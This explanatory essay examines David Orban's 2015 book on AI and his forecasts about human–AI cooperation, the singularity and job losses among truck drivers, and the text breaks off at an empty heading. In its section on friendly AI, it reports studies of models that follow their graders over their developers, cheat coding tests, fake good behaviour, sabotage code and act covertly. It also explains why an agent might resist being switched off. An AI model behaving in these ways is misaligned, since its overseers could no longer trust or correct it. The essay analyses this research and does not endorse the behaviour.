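# David Orban's "Something New: AIs and Us" (2015): its claims, its reception and its forecasts

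## What is the book, and who wrote it?

*Something New: AIs and Us* is a short popular book on artificial intelligence (AI) by David Orban, an entrepreneur, investor and public speaker from Budapest. Orban finished it in 2015, and an Italian version, which appears to be the same book, went on sale that autumn. It is about what may happen to people once machines can pursue goals as varied as ours. Orban thinks the arrival of such machines could be as large a break as the arrival of humankind, and he expects humans and AIs to build a shared civilisation afterwards. In *Ten Years Later*, written about a decade after the book, Orban called it a book that "almost no one asked for" and said its central argument was that AI makes sense only at the level of a whole civilisation, and that looking at single minds misses most of it.

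### Orban's career

Orban studied physics at the universities of Milan and Padua and then went into business. According to *David Orban*, a profile by the speakers' agency Grupo BCC, he founded Dotwords, a translation company in Milan, and for four years ran Dotsub, a New York firm whose software captions and translates online video. He also co-founded Startupbusiness, which iPress Live describes as a social network for Italian start-ups.

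Orban then moved into investing. *Who is David?*, the biography on his own site, dates his first Bitcoin investments to 2010 and lists several blockchain companies he has advised or invested in. His fund, Network Society Ventures, backs very young companies working on decentralised networks and what he calls exponential technologies. He also set up Network Society Research, a think tank in London, and wrote a second book on the same theme, arguing that decentralised technology is taking over tasks that governments and corporations used to perform centrally.

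Orban's most relevant affiliation for *Something New* is with Singularity University, where he taught and advised, and whose Italian branch he led as president. Live Forever Club's *David Orban* notes that, despite its name, it is an American company that sells executive courses, runs a business incubator and does consulting. One of its founders was Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist who did most to popularise the idea of a technological singularity, and Startupbusiness' *Ray Kurzweil and the singularity, how it is approaching* records that Orban knows him from there. In Regione Lombardia's interview *I have a microchip under my skin*, Orban said the school's main message is that the technologies people already have are the foundation for solving global problems, and that they are accelerating. The microchip in the title is in his hand, and he can pay for coffee with it where the equipment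 allows. He has also chaired Humanity+, a transhumanist organisation, which favours using technology to extend human abilities and lifespans.

Orban came to the subject as an investor and a teacher of executives, and had no record as an AI researcher. He also had a stake in it. The fund, the courses and more than a hundred keynote speeches all depend on audiences believing that technology is speeding up, though this does not make the belief wrong. Nearly everything on record about his career comes from Orban himself or from organisations that have booked, published or worked with him.

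### Editions, dates and licence

Hoepli, of Milan, published *Singolarità. Con che velocità arriverà il futuro* ("Singularity: how fast will the future arrive"). Ninja Marketing, an Italian marketing site, had the complete electronic text in October 2015 and expected the book in shops at the end of that month. In May 2016, Orban spoke about it at the Turin Book Fair, after giving an interview to "la Lettura", the cultural supplement of *Corriere della Sera*. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, where Orban has been an adviser, carries an English translation.

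The date of the first English edition is uncertain. The Kindle edition, Orban's *Something New* (2020), is listed at 100 pages, with a publication date of 12 October 2020. But Live Forever Club was already using the English title in May 2019, so either an earlier English edition existed or Orban had chosen the title by then. A Spanish edition followed at some point, and then a Hungarian one. Orban announced the Hungarian edition in *Radio Interview About The Technological Singularity*, a conversation with the Hungarian station TrendFM shortly before an October event. He mentions that anyone can use ChatGPT for free, which dates the interview to 2023 at the earliest.

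Orban later bought the rights back from the original publisher and released the full text in English, Italian, Spanish and Hungarian on somethingnew.davidorban.com. The Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence (CC BY 4.0) allows anyone to copy, translate, adapt or sell the text as long as they credit the author. Paperback and Kindle copies remain on sale. Judging by the order of posts on Orban's site, he released the text between October 2025 and his May 2026 talk on the rights of AIs. In the announcement, he named several things the book leaves out, including alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend.

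The Hoepli book is almost certainly *Something New* under another title, though the direct evidence is thin. Live Forever Club states that Hoepli published *Something New* in Italy as *Singolarità*. Orban confirms that an Italian edition exists and that he finished writing in 2015, which fits Hoepli's date, but he does not name the Italian publisher in his biography or his release announcement. The contents are better evidence. Ninja Marketing's preview of the Italian text and the Hungarian radio interview both have dinosaurs near the start, define the singularity by AIs that can alter themselves, and include a passage about what people should do tomorrow and the day after. Two different books by one author might share a definition, but they would be unlikely to share all three features.

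The editions may not match sentence for sentence, since even the blurb has changed. The Kindle listing refers to the consequences of "exponential acceleration", while the version in Orban's *Thank You*, his page for the book's readers, has "increasing acceleration". On the same page he advertises his courses on "jolting technologies", his later idea that the rate of acceleration is itself rising. The new wording fits that idea, and he may have revised the book's text in the same way.

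The title also varies, sometimes appearing with a question mark as *Something New?* Orban told the Hungarian interviewer András Érczfalvi that the question mark was deliberate, because how people frame a question decides where they look for answers. The phrase plays on the biblical line that there is nothing new under the sun. In Érczfalvi's paraphrase of the preface, Orban argues that the line no longer holds and that people cannot dismiss AI as another technical revolution like those they have survived before.

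### What the book contains

The order of topics below comes from Ninja Marketing's preview, which quotes the Italian text. The details of the opening chapter come from the Hungarian interview, whose host had read a chapter. Orban's interviews and talks show what he thought when he gave them, but a view he voiced in 2016 may not appear in a book he finished in 2015.

The Italian edition opens with an interview with the computer scientist Gianni Degli Antoni, from which Orban concludes that AI needs to be available to everybody. Early on, the book presents medicine as a field where AI will help, and it turns to ethics soon after.

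Orban then goes back to the history of technology, comparing the present with the age of the dinosaurs and the discovery of fire. In a remark that Érczfalvi picked out, he half-jokingly suggests that the dinosaurs may have died out because they had no telescopes, which would at least have shown them the meteor. His serious point is that survival depends on knowledge, because people have to observe and understand their surroundings, gather resources and plan. He traces this idea from Galileo to modern science.

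Exponential change is the technical core of Orban's argument. A quantity grows exponentially when it takes the same time to double however large it already is. If the doubling time is T, after a time t the quantity has grown by a factor of 2^(t/T). Orban's standard example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. At that rate, the number grows 32-fold in ten years and 1,024-fold in twenty. In the Lombardy interview he used a looser test, calling a technology exponential if its power can multiply by 8, 12 or 16 "in a given period". This test is of little use unless the length of the period is specified, because linear growth, which adds the same amount each year, will also eventually multiply a quantity by eight.

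The same part of the book covers S-curves, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and then flattens as a technology nears its limits. The early part of an S-curve looks just like an exponential, so forecasters cannot tell from early figures alone which of the two a technology is following. Kurzweil responds that a new technology takes over each time an old one flattens, which keeps the overall trend climbing.

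Orban then turns to AI, in what Ninja Marketing calls the key chapter. He considers how people might get strong AI systems to behave in a friendly way, and how people might prepare to live well in a world those systems have changed. Shorter discussions follow on the internet of things (everyday objects with sensors and network connections), talking to computers, and emotional computing (machines that recognise and respond to feelings). Orban also argues here that skills, passions and communities create value that can turn into economic and social benefits.

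The last part looks further and further ahead. Orban says people must first learn to adapt. He expects that "tomorrow", when strong AIs exist, they will recognise humans as valuable and share the aim of a rich global civilisation. For "the day after tomorrow", he foresees longer lives, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and a hybrid civilisation of humans and strong AIs. He closes by urging readers to take an active part.

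The book covers a lot of ground in about a hundred pages. Degli Antoni, Galileo, Moore's law, smart objects and cryonics would each fill a chapter in a longer work, so readers can expect a survey of ideas with little room for proof.

### Narrow AI, strong AI and the singularity

Narrow AI is AI built for one kind of task. In the 2016 interview, Orban gives the example of a driverless car's vision system, which may be very good at spotting a red light but can do nothing else. The English translation uses "restricted" instead of "narrow", probably from the Italian *ristretta*.

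Orban uses "strong AI" to mean AI that can adapt itself to reach many kinds of goals. His two examples are a space probe that chooses its own route and experiments, and a system for running a city that can forecast an ageing population or a changing climate and find suitable responses across energy, schools and regulation. Philosophers often use "strong AI" in another sense, which John Searle introduced in 1980, for the claim that a suitably programmed computer would literally have a mind. Orban's definition concerns what a system can do, so it is closer to what researchers call artificial general intelligence (AGI). However, he does not specify how many kinds of goals a system must handle, or how much of the adapting it must do by itself, so it is hard to say when strong AI would have arrived.

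Orban has defined the technological singularity in several ways. The 2016 interviewer summarised his view of it as the hypothetical moment when, with increasingly powerful computers, the world passes from narrow to strong AI. In the Hungarian interview, Orban described the concept as he introduces it in the book, with the stricter requirement that AIs can change their own nature because they understand how people programmed them. Ninja Marketing's preview is consistent with this definition. The two thresholds differ because a system could pursue many kinds of goal for years without rewriting itself. The blurb uses a third, more dramatic wording, the moment when AI "could take over", with a forecast of 20 to 30 years.

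In June 2024, Orban wrote a preface to the Italian edition of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer*. Apogeo's *Prefazione* (2024) describes the singularity as the moment when people connect their brains to the cloud and expand their intelligence a million times. Here humans cross the threshold, whereas in 2016 machines did. The book's singularity could easily happen without the preface's, if engineers built self-improving AI and nobody ever connected a brain to it.

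Orban was probably adopting the vocabulary of Kurzweil's book, which he was introducing. In his own introduction to the same edition, Apogeo's *La singolarità è più vicina*, Kurzweil uses "singularity" for a vast expansion of human intelligence and consciousness. He borrowed the word from mathematics, where it marks a point at which a function has no defined value, as in division by zero, and from physics, where it marks the infinite density at the centre of a black hole. Kurzweil stresses that he means it as a metaphor, since exponential growth never becomes infinite. He is right about the mathematics, because 2^(t/T) is enormous for large t but finite at every moment, whereas a quantity growing like 1/(c − t) goes to infinity as t approaches the date c.

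Orban gave another version of the singularity hypothesis on the mailing list of Nexa, an internet research centre in Turin. He based it on the assumption that humans face fundamental limits in explaining AGI and, ultimately, reality itself. This version concerns human understanding, and it keeps an old part of the idea, that nobody living before the singularity can see far beyond it. The versions about machines are the ones that matter for judging the book. They share a hypothetical point at which AI becomes able to improve itself or pursue general goals, after which change is hard to foresee.

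### The debate in 2014 and 2015

Orban was writing during a public argument about whether such machines would be a catastrophe. In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argues that an AI far more capable than humans might be impossible to control, and that its intelligence would not guarantee humane goals. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had been making similar arguments online for some fifteen years. That October the entrepreneur Elon Musk compared building AI to summoning a demon, and in December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race. Kurzweil was more optimistic. His 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* argued that the power of technology grows exponentially and that humans would merge with their machines, with the singularity due in 2045. But in *Le sei epoche*, the opening chapter of the Italian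 edition, he admits that he is still not entirely at ease with all the consequences. The systems that existed offered little evidence for either side. Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, was advancing, but as Orban recalls, foundation models (large general-purpose models such as those behind today's chatbots) did not exist, and most conversations were about robots and a distant future. Asked in 2016 about Musk and Hawking, Orban said that there were no guarantees and that he was "cautiously optimistic".

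## Why does Orban call AI something new, and why does he expect it to cooperate with us?

Orban's case for calling AI new begins with the claim that technology has always changed its users. The book compares the age of fire with the present, and ten years later Orban summed up the idea by saying that technology "shapes what humanity is". There is good evidence for this. After people in Europe and parts of Africa began keeping dairy animals, gene variants that let adults digest milk spread widely within a few thousand years, so a farming technique changed human bodies. The anthropologist Richard Wrangham has argued that cooking had a larger effect much earlier, because cooked food yields more energy and could have fed a bigger brain. Researchers still dispute this, because the oldest secure traces of fire use are about a million years old and our ancestors' brains had started getting bigger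 well before then.

Humans were also a break in evolution. According to the blurb for Orban's book, humankind has had an ever wider and deeper impact on the planet's evolution. Other animals change mainly as their genes change, over many generations, but people can teach each other, so one person's discovery can spread within years and later generations can build on it. The blurb raises the possibility that replicating human intelligence would be a second break of the same size.

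If technologies such as fire have shaped humans all along, Orban needs a reason to think AI differs in kind and isn't just the next tool. He gives it most clearly in *We Are About to Colonize the Solar System*, a recent interview with the Italian news agency Adnkronos. He says that AI programs are about to start building their own future versions, and he calls this a "phase change" in the history of civilisation. Humans can change their tools and customs but can barely change the design of their own brains. A system that could redesign itself would not have that limit, and most of his argument that AI is new depends on this premise.

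A phase change is abrupt, as when water that has warmed steadily begins to boil. Yet in *Ten Years Later* Orban writes that the book failed to anticipate a transition without a single rupture, which he calls "a rolling transformation" spread unevenly across institutions and regions. Both descriptions can be true. The arrival of humankind took hundreds of thousands of years and looks sudden only from a great distance, so AI could be a break on the scale of evolution and still feel gradual to the people living through it. But then we can infer little from the claim about any particular decade, and it becomes hard to refute.

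Orban also measures novelty by how far the consequences of a decision reach. In the Adnkronos interview, he says a Chinese emperor shaped centuries of history by calling back his fleet. He argues that decisions made now could affect the whole solar system, and that if no other technological civilisation exists, only humans can spread life and thought through the universe. This argument depends on people or machines settling space, and it could hold even if no AI ever redesigned itself.

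### Civilisation or individual minds?

Orban later said that the book was about civilisation and that a focus on single minds misses the point. This only partly fits the 2015 text. The passages that Ninja Marketing quotes do describe humans and AIs building "a rich global civilisation", and communities turning skills and passions into value for everyone.

But those passages also treat strong AIs as individuals that recognise people as valuable, respect their opinions and share their goal. Orban's definition of strong AI likewise concerns what one system can do. An argument at the level of civilisation would need to explain who owns the systems and how states and firms compete over them, and Orban concedes that the book mostly sets aside concentrated capital, platforms and geopolitics. The book therefore raised the civilisation theme in 2015 but lacked the explanation needed to make it the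 central argument. Orban seems to have sharpened the claim in hindsight.

### What kind of partners?

Orban expects AIs to be very unlike the robots in films. In the 2016 interview that IEET carries, he calls the Hollywood versions, which "thirst for women or power", naïve and almost childish. His own example is a space probe that needs neither hands nor Earth-like gravity. It would be tiny enough for a laser beam to push through space, and there would be billions of copies, so losing a few million would not matter.

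Orban rejects the assumption that AIs will crave power as humans do, but his forecast that they will cooperate with us assumes they will respect our opinions as decent humans would. If the first assumption is naïve, so is the second. He could still be right that AIs will cooperate, but he needs an argument that does not rely on their resembling people.

In the book, Orban predicts that humans and strong AIs will eventually form a hybrid civilisation that will "continue the adventure". "Hybrid" could mean two populations living side by side, or beings that are part human and part machine. Ninja Marketing's preview supports both readings, since it links this future to longer lives and cryonics, which Orban expects to change our minds. In the Adnkronos interview, Orban leans towards merging. He says that people and AIs are straining to understand each other through keyboards and speech, and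 that brain–computer interfaces, which now help paralysed patients communicate, will spread to healthy people who want them. Merging might make cooperation easier for those who choose it, but it wouldn't help with those who refuse, and Orban expects some people to find the idea hard to accept.

### Two grounds for optimism

Orban gives two reasons for expecting cooperation and does not separate them. One is the convergence claim, that a sufficiently intelligent AI would come to value cooperation with humans on its own. It appears in the book's forecast that strong AIs "will recognise us as valuable". Ninja Marketing quotes only the end of that sentence, so the beginning might have contained a condition, such as "if we build them well". Orban removes most of the doubt in *Ten Years Later*, where he says the book assumed that "sufficiently advanced intelligences would recognize the value of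 cooperation".

Orban claims that AIs will be friendly if people build and reward them well. In another passage from the Ninja Marketing preview, he sees "hope" that, with enough resources, effort and intelligence, people will be able to make strong AIs friendly. He repeated the idea in a 2016 interview, saying that the systems' goals will depend on how people "incentivize and design them" and on the moral principles inside them.

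The claims are in tension. If an AI's goals depend on its incentives, bad incentives should produce bad goals, and intelligence alone will not prevent that. The claims also lead to different policies. Someone who trusts convergence should worry mostly about the period before AIs are wise enough, while someone who trusts design should put a lot of effort into getting the training right.

To test convergence, researchers would have to give systems different goals, make them more capable, and see whether their values become more similar. To test design, they would have to check whether training produces the goals its developers intended, including when a system is unobserved or in an unfamiliar situation. A polite chatbot is weak evidence for convergence, because its developers trained it to be polite.

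In the Adnkronos interview, Orban also defends optimism on practical grounds. He says an optimist who is right makes things better for everyone, while a pessimist who is right makes them worse. This leaves out what happens when each is wrong. Misplaced optimism about a start-up does limited damage, and Orban praises Silicon Valley for letting founders fail and try again. If people misjudge an AI they cannot control, they may not get a second attempt. His argument works for risks that people can recover from, but he and the pessimists disagree about whether strong AI is one of them.

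### Would intelligence bring cooperation by itself?

The main objection to the convergence claim is Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the idea that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends.

A standard model of rational choice shows why the thesis is plausible. The agent picks the action a that gives the highest value of

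Σ P(s | a) × U(s),

where the sum runs over possible outcomes s, P(s | a) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(s) is how much the agent values it. A more intelligent agent estimates the probabilities better and considers more actions. Nothing in the formula makes it change U. If U counts only paperclips, greater intelligence yields more paperclips.

A second argument, which Bostrom shares with the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, is that agents with very different final goals have similar reasons to keep running and gather resources. Suppose an agent has ten possible outcomes, one of which is being switched off, while the other nine require it to stay on. If its values for the ten are independent random draws from the same continuous distribution, it will prefer one of the other nine outcomes nine times in ten, and so have a reason to avoid being switched off.

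Orban's space probe illustrates, though he did not intend it to, how an AI could harm humans without hating them. Its final goal is exploration, which sounds harmless, but it ends up making billions of copies of itself and spreading through the solar system like a cloud. Whether it leaves enough matter and energy for humans depends on whether its goals include their welfare.

Both arguments have limits. Orthogonality is about which minds are possible, so it refutes the idea that a highly intelligent AI must be kind, but it does not show that the AIs people build will be unkind. Developers don't choose goals at random. An AI might also cooperate for practical reasons while humans can help or hurt it, but that cooperation would last only as long as the balance of power, which is much less than the lasting respect Orban predicts.

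The best defence of the convergence claim comes from philosophers who think that reason constrains values. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be consistent, but his preference seems irrational, which suggests that goals themselves can be mistaken. In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2021), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that the pessimists rely on two different ideas of intelligence. An AI needs general intelligence to outthink humanity in every field, and that should include the ability to reflect on its own goals. The claim that it would keep a foolish goal forever seems to rest on a narrower idea of intelligence, as skill in choosing means. An AI with general intelligence might question a goal such as making paperclips, as it could question anything else.

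This is a serious reply, but it leaves two gaps. An AI could work out that its goal is foolish and not care, just as a person can agree that smoking is a bad idea and keep smoking. And even if an AI found the moral truth, acting on it might not be good for humans. An AI persuaded that it should maximise total happiness might replace humans with beings that are happier and need fewer resources. Orban's argument requires AIs to converge on valuing humans in particular, which is a stronger claim than that they will converge on morality.

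Orban also weakens his convergence claim by describing the singularity as a "veil" beyond which prediction becomes much less reliable, because some of the old rules may no longer hold. If so, he has little basis for saying how AIs will feel about people after the singularity. The claim may be true, but neither the book's published passages nor Orban's later remarks give a reason to rely on it.

### Can people build friendly AIs?

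The design claim is more modest and easier to test. In the 2016 interview with IEET, Orban supported it with the example of driverless cars. They have to get their passengers to a destination, but they stop at red lights because their engineers put limits on how they could reach it.

The red-light example is less reassuring now than it was in 2015. An engineer can write a rule about red lights and later read it back, but developers of large AI models mostly shape behaviour through training. In reinforcement learning, which is part of that training, a person or program scores the model's attempts, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Nobody writes down the resulting goals, so developers have to infer them from experiments.

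Several of these experiments show that incentives can teach a model something its developers did not intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run. They taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then tested which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more. The run had no safety training, so the result does not show that finished products behave this way, but it does show how a model could look friendly when its grader rewards friendliness and behave differently when the grader rewards something else.

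A flawed incentive can also affect a model's behaviour well beyond the task where it occurred. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about how to cheat the tests in coding tasks, then trained it on tasks where it could do so. The model learned to cheat, but also began to fake good behaviour and sabotage code in other settings. Ordinary safety training fixed its conduct in chat but left problems when it worked as an agent. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The effect of a reward seems to depend partly on how the model interprets it.

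The evidence is more favourable to Orban's remark about moral principles. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, taught o3 to read and reason about a set of principles against secretly breaking rules or deceiving people. The share of tests in which it took covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. Part of this drop may have occurred because the model more often recognised that it was being tested, which the researchers found reduced covert behaviour in itself.

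Orban was right, then, that an AI's goals depend on how people reward and design it. His hope that people can therefore choose those goals has less support. Training can clearly make models behave better, but developers cannot yet confirm that a model has the goals they wanted. They would need to do so before trusting a system they could no longer correct.

### The science of morality

Even if training worked perfectly, people would still have to decide what to train for. In the IEET interview, Orban proposed addressing this with a worldwide programme on "the science of morality", on the scale of the Apollo missions. He complained that humanity has improved its farming and engineering for centuries while its ethics still rests on Bronze Age clay tablets. Bridge builders can consult a science to make sure a bridge stands, and he thought the engineers who write rules for driverless cars deserve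 a science to consult too.

The comparison with bridges is limited because everybody agrees that a bridge should stay up, while people disagree about some moral questions. Edmond Awad and colleagues, in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018), collected about 40 million answers from people in 233 countries and territories on whom a driverless car should save in an unavoidable crash. Most people preferred to save more lives and to save humans over animals, but the strength of other preferences, such as saving the young, varied between regions. A science can describe such judgements in detail, but it cannot determine which region is right without an assumption about what makes a moral judgement correct.

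Some of Orban's programme would survive this objection. Researchers could find out where people agree and which institutions handle disagreement without violence. Their findings would be less certain than an engineer's knowledge of a bridge, but they would help AI developers a good deal. Developers would still have to solve the technical problem of building the right values into a model.

### Orban's concession, and rights for AIs

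Orban has since lost much of his confidence in convergence. In *Ten Years Later*, which Goodreads dates to 19 December 2025, he writes that the assumption about cooperation needs "far more rigorous treatment". He says he changed his mind after watching human institutions pursue misaligned incentives, with algorithms making the results worse. This is a good reason, because people are intelligent and usually understand the value of cooperation, yet still fail to cooperate when their incentives discourage it.

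He now calls alignment an engineering, economic and institutional problem, and would address it by designing institutions as well as models. This view is closer to the design claim and far from an Apollo programme for ethics. He is a little generous to himself in calling the omission a marker of its time. The experiments were not available in 2015, but Bostrom had published the philosophical objection a year earlier.

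On 22 May 2026 Orban returned to relations between humans and AIs in a talk at Bicocca, in Milan, titled *Artificial Persons, Human Freedoms*. Its subtitle, on his site, presents the rights of AIs as "a path to flourishing in the 21st century". The book had predicted that AIs would respect humans, while the talk is about what humans should grant to AIs. "Human Freedoms" recalls his keynote in Dubai in September 2025, where he said that AI and robots would give people new degrees of freedom. Judging by the talk's title and subtitle, Orban still hopes that both sides will gain, but now sees this as depending on a legal and political choice.

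Such a choice could support cooperation without any convergence of values. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under present law humans and advanced AIs are likely to face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack. Suppose, for illustration, that mutual peace is worth 3 to each side and mutual attack is worth 1, while a side that attacks a peaceful opponent gets 5 and leaves the opponent with 0. Attacking yields more whether the other side stays peaceful (5 rather than 3) or attacks (1 rather than 0), so both sides attack and get 1 each.

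Salib and Goldstein would let AIs make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can, so that humans and AIs could profit from many small exchanges. If trade raised the value of peace from 3 to 6 in the example, attacking a peaceful partner would no longer be the better choice. But each side would still attack if it expected the other to, so both would need some reason to trust each other. Peace would also depend on the gains lasting, and an AI that could do everything more cheaply than humans might eventually get more from taking their land and energy than from trading with them.

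Other arguments for AI rights start from what AIs are. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) draw on the philosopher John Rawls, who based political personhood on the capacities for a sense of justice and for a conception of the good, and set aside the usual question of whether an AI can feel. This approach suits Orban's hybrid civilisation fairly well, because a being with a sense of justice can take part in fair cooperation. It would also make training results matter even more, since a model might only imitate a sense of justice to satisfy its grader.

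The idea has political support. Brakel (2026) reports in *Should AIs be people too?* that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed "non-human corporations" in June 2026. But property rights would give AIs lawful control of the resources that Bostrom and Omohundro expect them to seek. It is also unclear how a court should count the rights of a system that exists in billions of copies, like Orban's probe.

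## What does Orban say automation will do to work?

The published passages of *Something New* contain very little about jobs. The closest is a line, quoted by Ninja Marketing, about skills, passions and communities creating value. They do create value in a broad sense, as when a choir improves its members' lives, but that value may not provide anyone with an income unless someone pays for it.

Orban gave a fuller and more worried argument in the 2016 interview that IEET carries. He said narrow AI was already putting people out of work, so society should revise its social contract, which today gives people income, standing and security mostly through work. Once driverless cars reach critical mass, he said, two million American truckers "will be out of a job". People tell them to become web designers, but the average driver is 55 and has little time to build new skills. Orban also thought that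 work is a poor purpose for a life, and that people need other ways to be constructive members of society. He wanted a debate about a citizen's income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, but he did not know whether it was the answer.

The worry that machines will put people out of work is older than computers. The New York Review of Books traces the term "technological unemployment" to a 1930 essay by the economist John Maynard Keynes, who thought it "a temporary phase of maladjustment". Such unemployment happens when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. The damage depends on the difference in speed, and even a temporary phase can last longer than a 55-year-old driver's remaining career.

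### Two million truck drivers

Orban's number of drivers was about right. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 1.9 million drivers of heavy trucks in 2016. His age figure was too high, since the Census Bureau put truckers' median age at 46 in a 2019 analysis. He had lowered his figure to a median of 50 by spring 2024, when he talked with the futurist Brett King in *Guest on The Futurists Live*.

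The age error weakens his case. Drivers of 55 are hard to retrain, but they are also close to retirement, so few of them would lose their jobs if automation were slow. As a simple model of the effect, suppose two million drivers are spread evenly across all ages up to 65, when they retire. Driverless trucks take over the jobs at a steady rate for T years, and firms hire nobody new and dismiss the youngest first. If the drivers' ages span S years, a share T/S of them will retire before the last job is automated. An average age of 46 means ages from 27 to 65, so S is 38. An average of 55 means ages from 45 to 65, so S is 20.

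| Years until all trucks are driverless | Average age 46: retire first | Average age 46: lose their jobs | Average age 55: retire first | Average age 55: lose their jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.26 million | 1.74 million | 0.5 million | 1.5 million |
| 10 | 0.53 million | 1.47 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| 20 | 1.05 million | 0.95 million | 2 million | 0 |

If firms dismissed drivers at random, half as many would retire before losing their jobs. Either way, Orban is broadly right if the change takes five years. If it takes twenty, his figure for drivers' ages implies that firms could avoid dismissing anyone.

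The model leaves out drivers who move to other work, and their departures would reduce the number of dismissals. It also wrongly treats all trucking jobs as equally easy to automate. In a 2018 study for the University of California, Berkeley, the sociologist Steve Viscelli estimated that about 294,000 long-distance jobs were most at risk, because driverless trucks suit motorways better than city streets and loading docks. Orban told King that the loss could be 90% or more, reasoning that convoys of ten trucks might need only one driver. That might hold for long motorway routes, but convoys don't suit deliveries around a town.

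### Driverless vehicles in 2026

Ten years after the interview, driverless trucks have started working commercially, but in tiny numbers. Paxton (2026), in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, reports that the American developer Aurora's autonomous vehicles had driven 440,000 miles by June. He says that many start-ups in the sector failed in the early 2020s and that trucking firms find it increasingly hard to hire human drivers. Aurora plans to have 200 driverless trucks on the road by the end of 2026, according to the Chinese financial site 中财网 (2026), in *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光*. The haulage company Hirschbach intends to add 500 in 2027 and 2028. Aurora lost $270 million in the second quarter on revenue of $2 million.

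Other firms are at an earlier stage. Kodiak told the trade press that its safety case, the argument that its trucks are safe enough to run without a driver, was 93% complete. Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the company's target for starting long-haul service. California has only just begun to allow tests. Popa (2026) reports in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that Aurora and Kodiak got the first permits there days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed.

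Production may soon speed up. According to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026), Aurora's manufacturing partner, Roush, aims to reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026. If each truck did the work of two drivers, because it doesn't need to sleep, that would replace 2,000 jobs a year. In the model where drivers' average age is 46, more than 50,000 would retire each year, so hardly anyone would have to lose a job at that rate of production.

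Orban would object that this is linear thinking, and he'd have a point. If production doubled every year from 1,000, just over a million driverless trucks would be on the road after ten years, enough to replace all two million drivers. Three-quarters of the jobs would go in the last two years. In the early years, firms would also have hired young people to replace retiring drivers, and these recruits would lose their jobs too. Exponential growth makes his warning much more serious, but nine straight doublings is a lot to expect from an industry that still has to deal with snow, regulators and large losses.

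Driverless taxis are much further along. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reports that Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now serves the public in 14 cities. Bloomberg estimates relayed by Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, add up to more than 3,600 cars, about a third of them in San Francisco. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, found in the state regulator's data that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week. Its cars had no passenger for nearly half the miles they drove. Driverless cars came before driverless trucks, which have needed years of separate work, whereas Orban had assumed that truckers would lose their jobs as soon as driverless cars took off.

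Truck drivers have lost few jobs to AI so far. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 2.2 million heavy-truck drivers in 2024, more than when Orban gave his interview. Haulage firms cut staff after 2022, when the pandemic freight boom ended, and the carrier Yellow closed in 2023 with about 30,000 employees. Driverless trucks can't have caused those losses, because Aurora only began driverless commercial deliveries in 2025.

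### Office jobs and labour's share of income

Orban expected office workers to be next. In the Regione Lombardia interview, probably from 2017, he predicted that white-collar employees would disappear, and asked whether a life behind a desk was worth missing. By 2024 he had examples. He told King that the florist 1-800-Flowers had not hired some 3,000 people for the Valentine's season because a chatbot now handled the orders, and that about 30 people ran Telegram, a messaging service with close to a billion users. The florist is the better example, because Telegram shows that a software firm can stay small but did not replace a large staff with AI.

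Broader studies disagree on how much AI has changed employment. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) used American payroll records to compare jobs by how easily AI can do them. After late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by 13% in the jobs AI can do most easily, relative to the jobs it can do least easily. The study compared workers within the same firms, so a general slump at technology companies is unlikely to explain all of the fall. But Humlum and Vestergaard's *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect on pay or hours. Both results could be right, since firms may stop hiring beginners long before they cut the pay of existing staff.

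If so, Orban worried about the wrong age group. In the American study, employment of older workers in the same exposed jobs held steady or grew. A 23-year-old can retrain more easily than a 55-year-old trucker, but needs a first job to learn in.

Some economists doubt that AI will leave fewer jobs. Autor (2024), a labour economist at MIT, calls that belief "misplaced". He argues that rich countries are short of workers rather than jobs, and that AI could let people without elite training do more expert work. This is a good argument about the number of jobs, but it is less reassuring about pay, because a job that more people can do may pay less.

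Labour's share of income, the part of output that goes to workers as pay and benefits, is a more direct measure of who is gaining. In American business outside farming, it was a little above 60% for most of the second half of the twentieth century. By late 2025 it was about 54%, the lowest since the official series began in 1947. AI can't explain most of the fall, because much of it came between 2000 and the early 2010s. Economists have blamed cheaper machinery, imports and the growth of dominant firms that need few staff for their size. AI may now be adding to the decline, but the overall figure doesn't show how much.

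### A citizen's income and the right not to adapt

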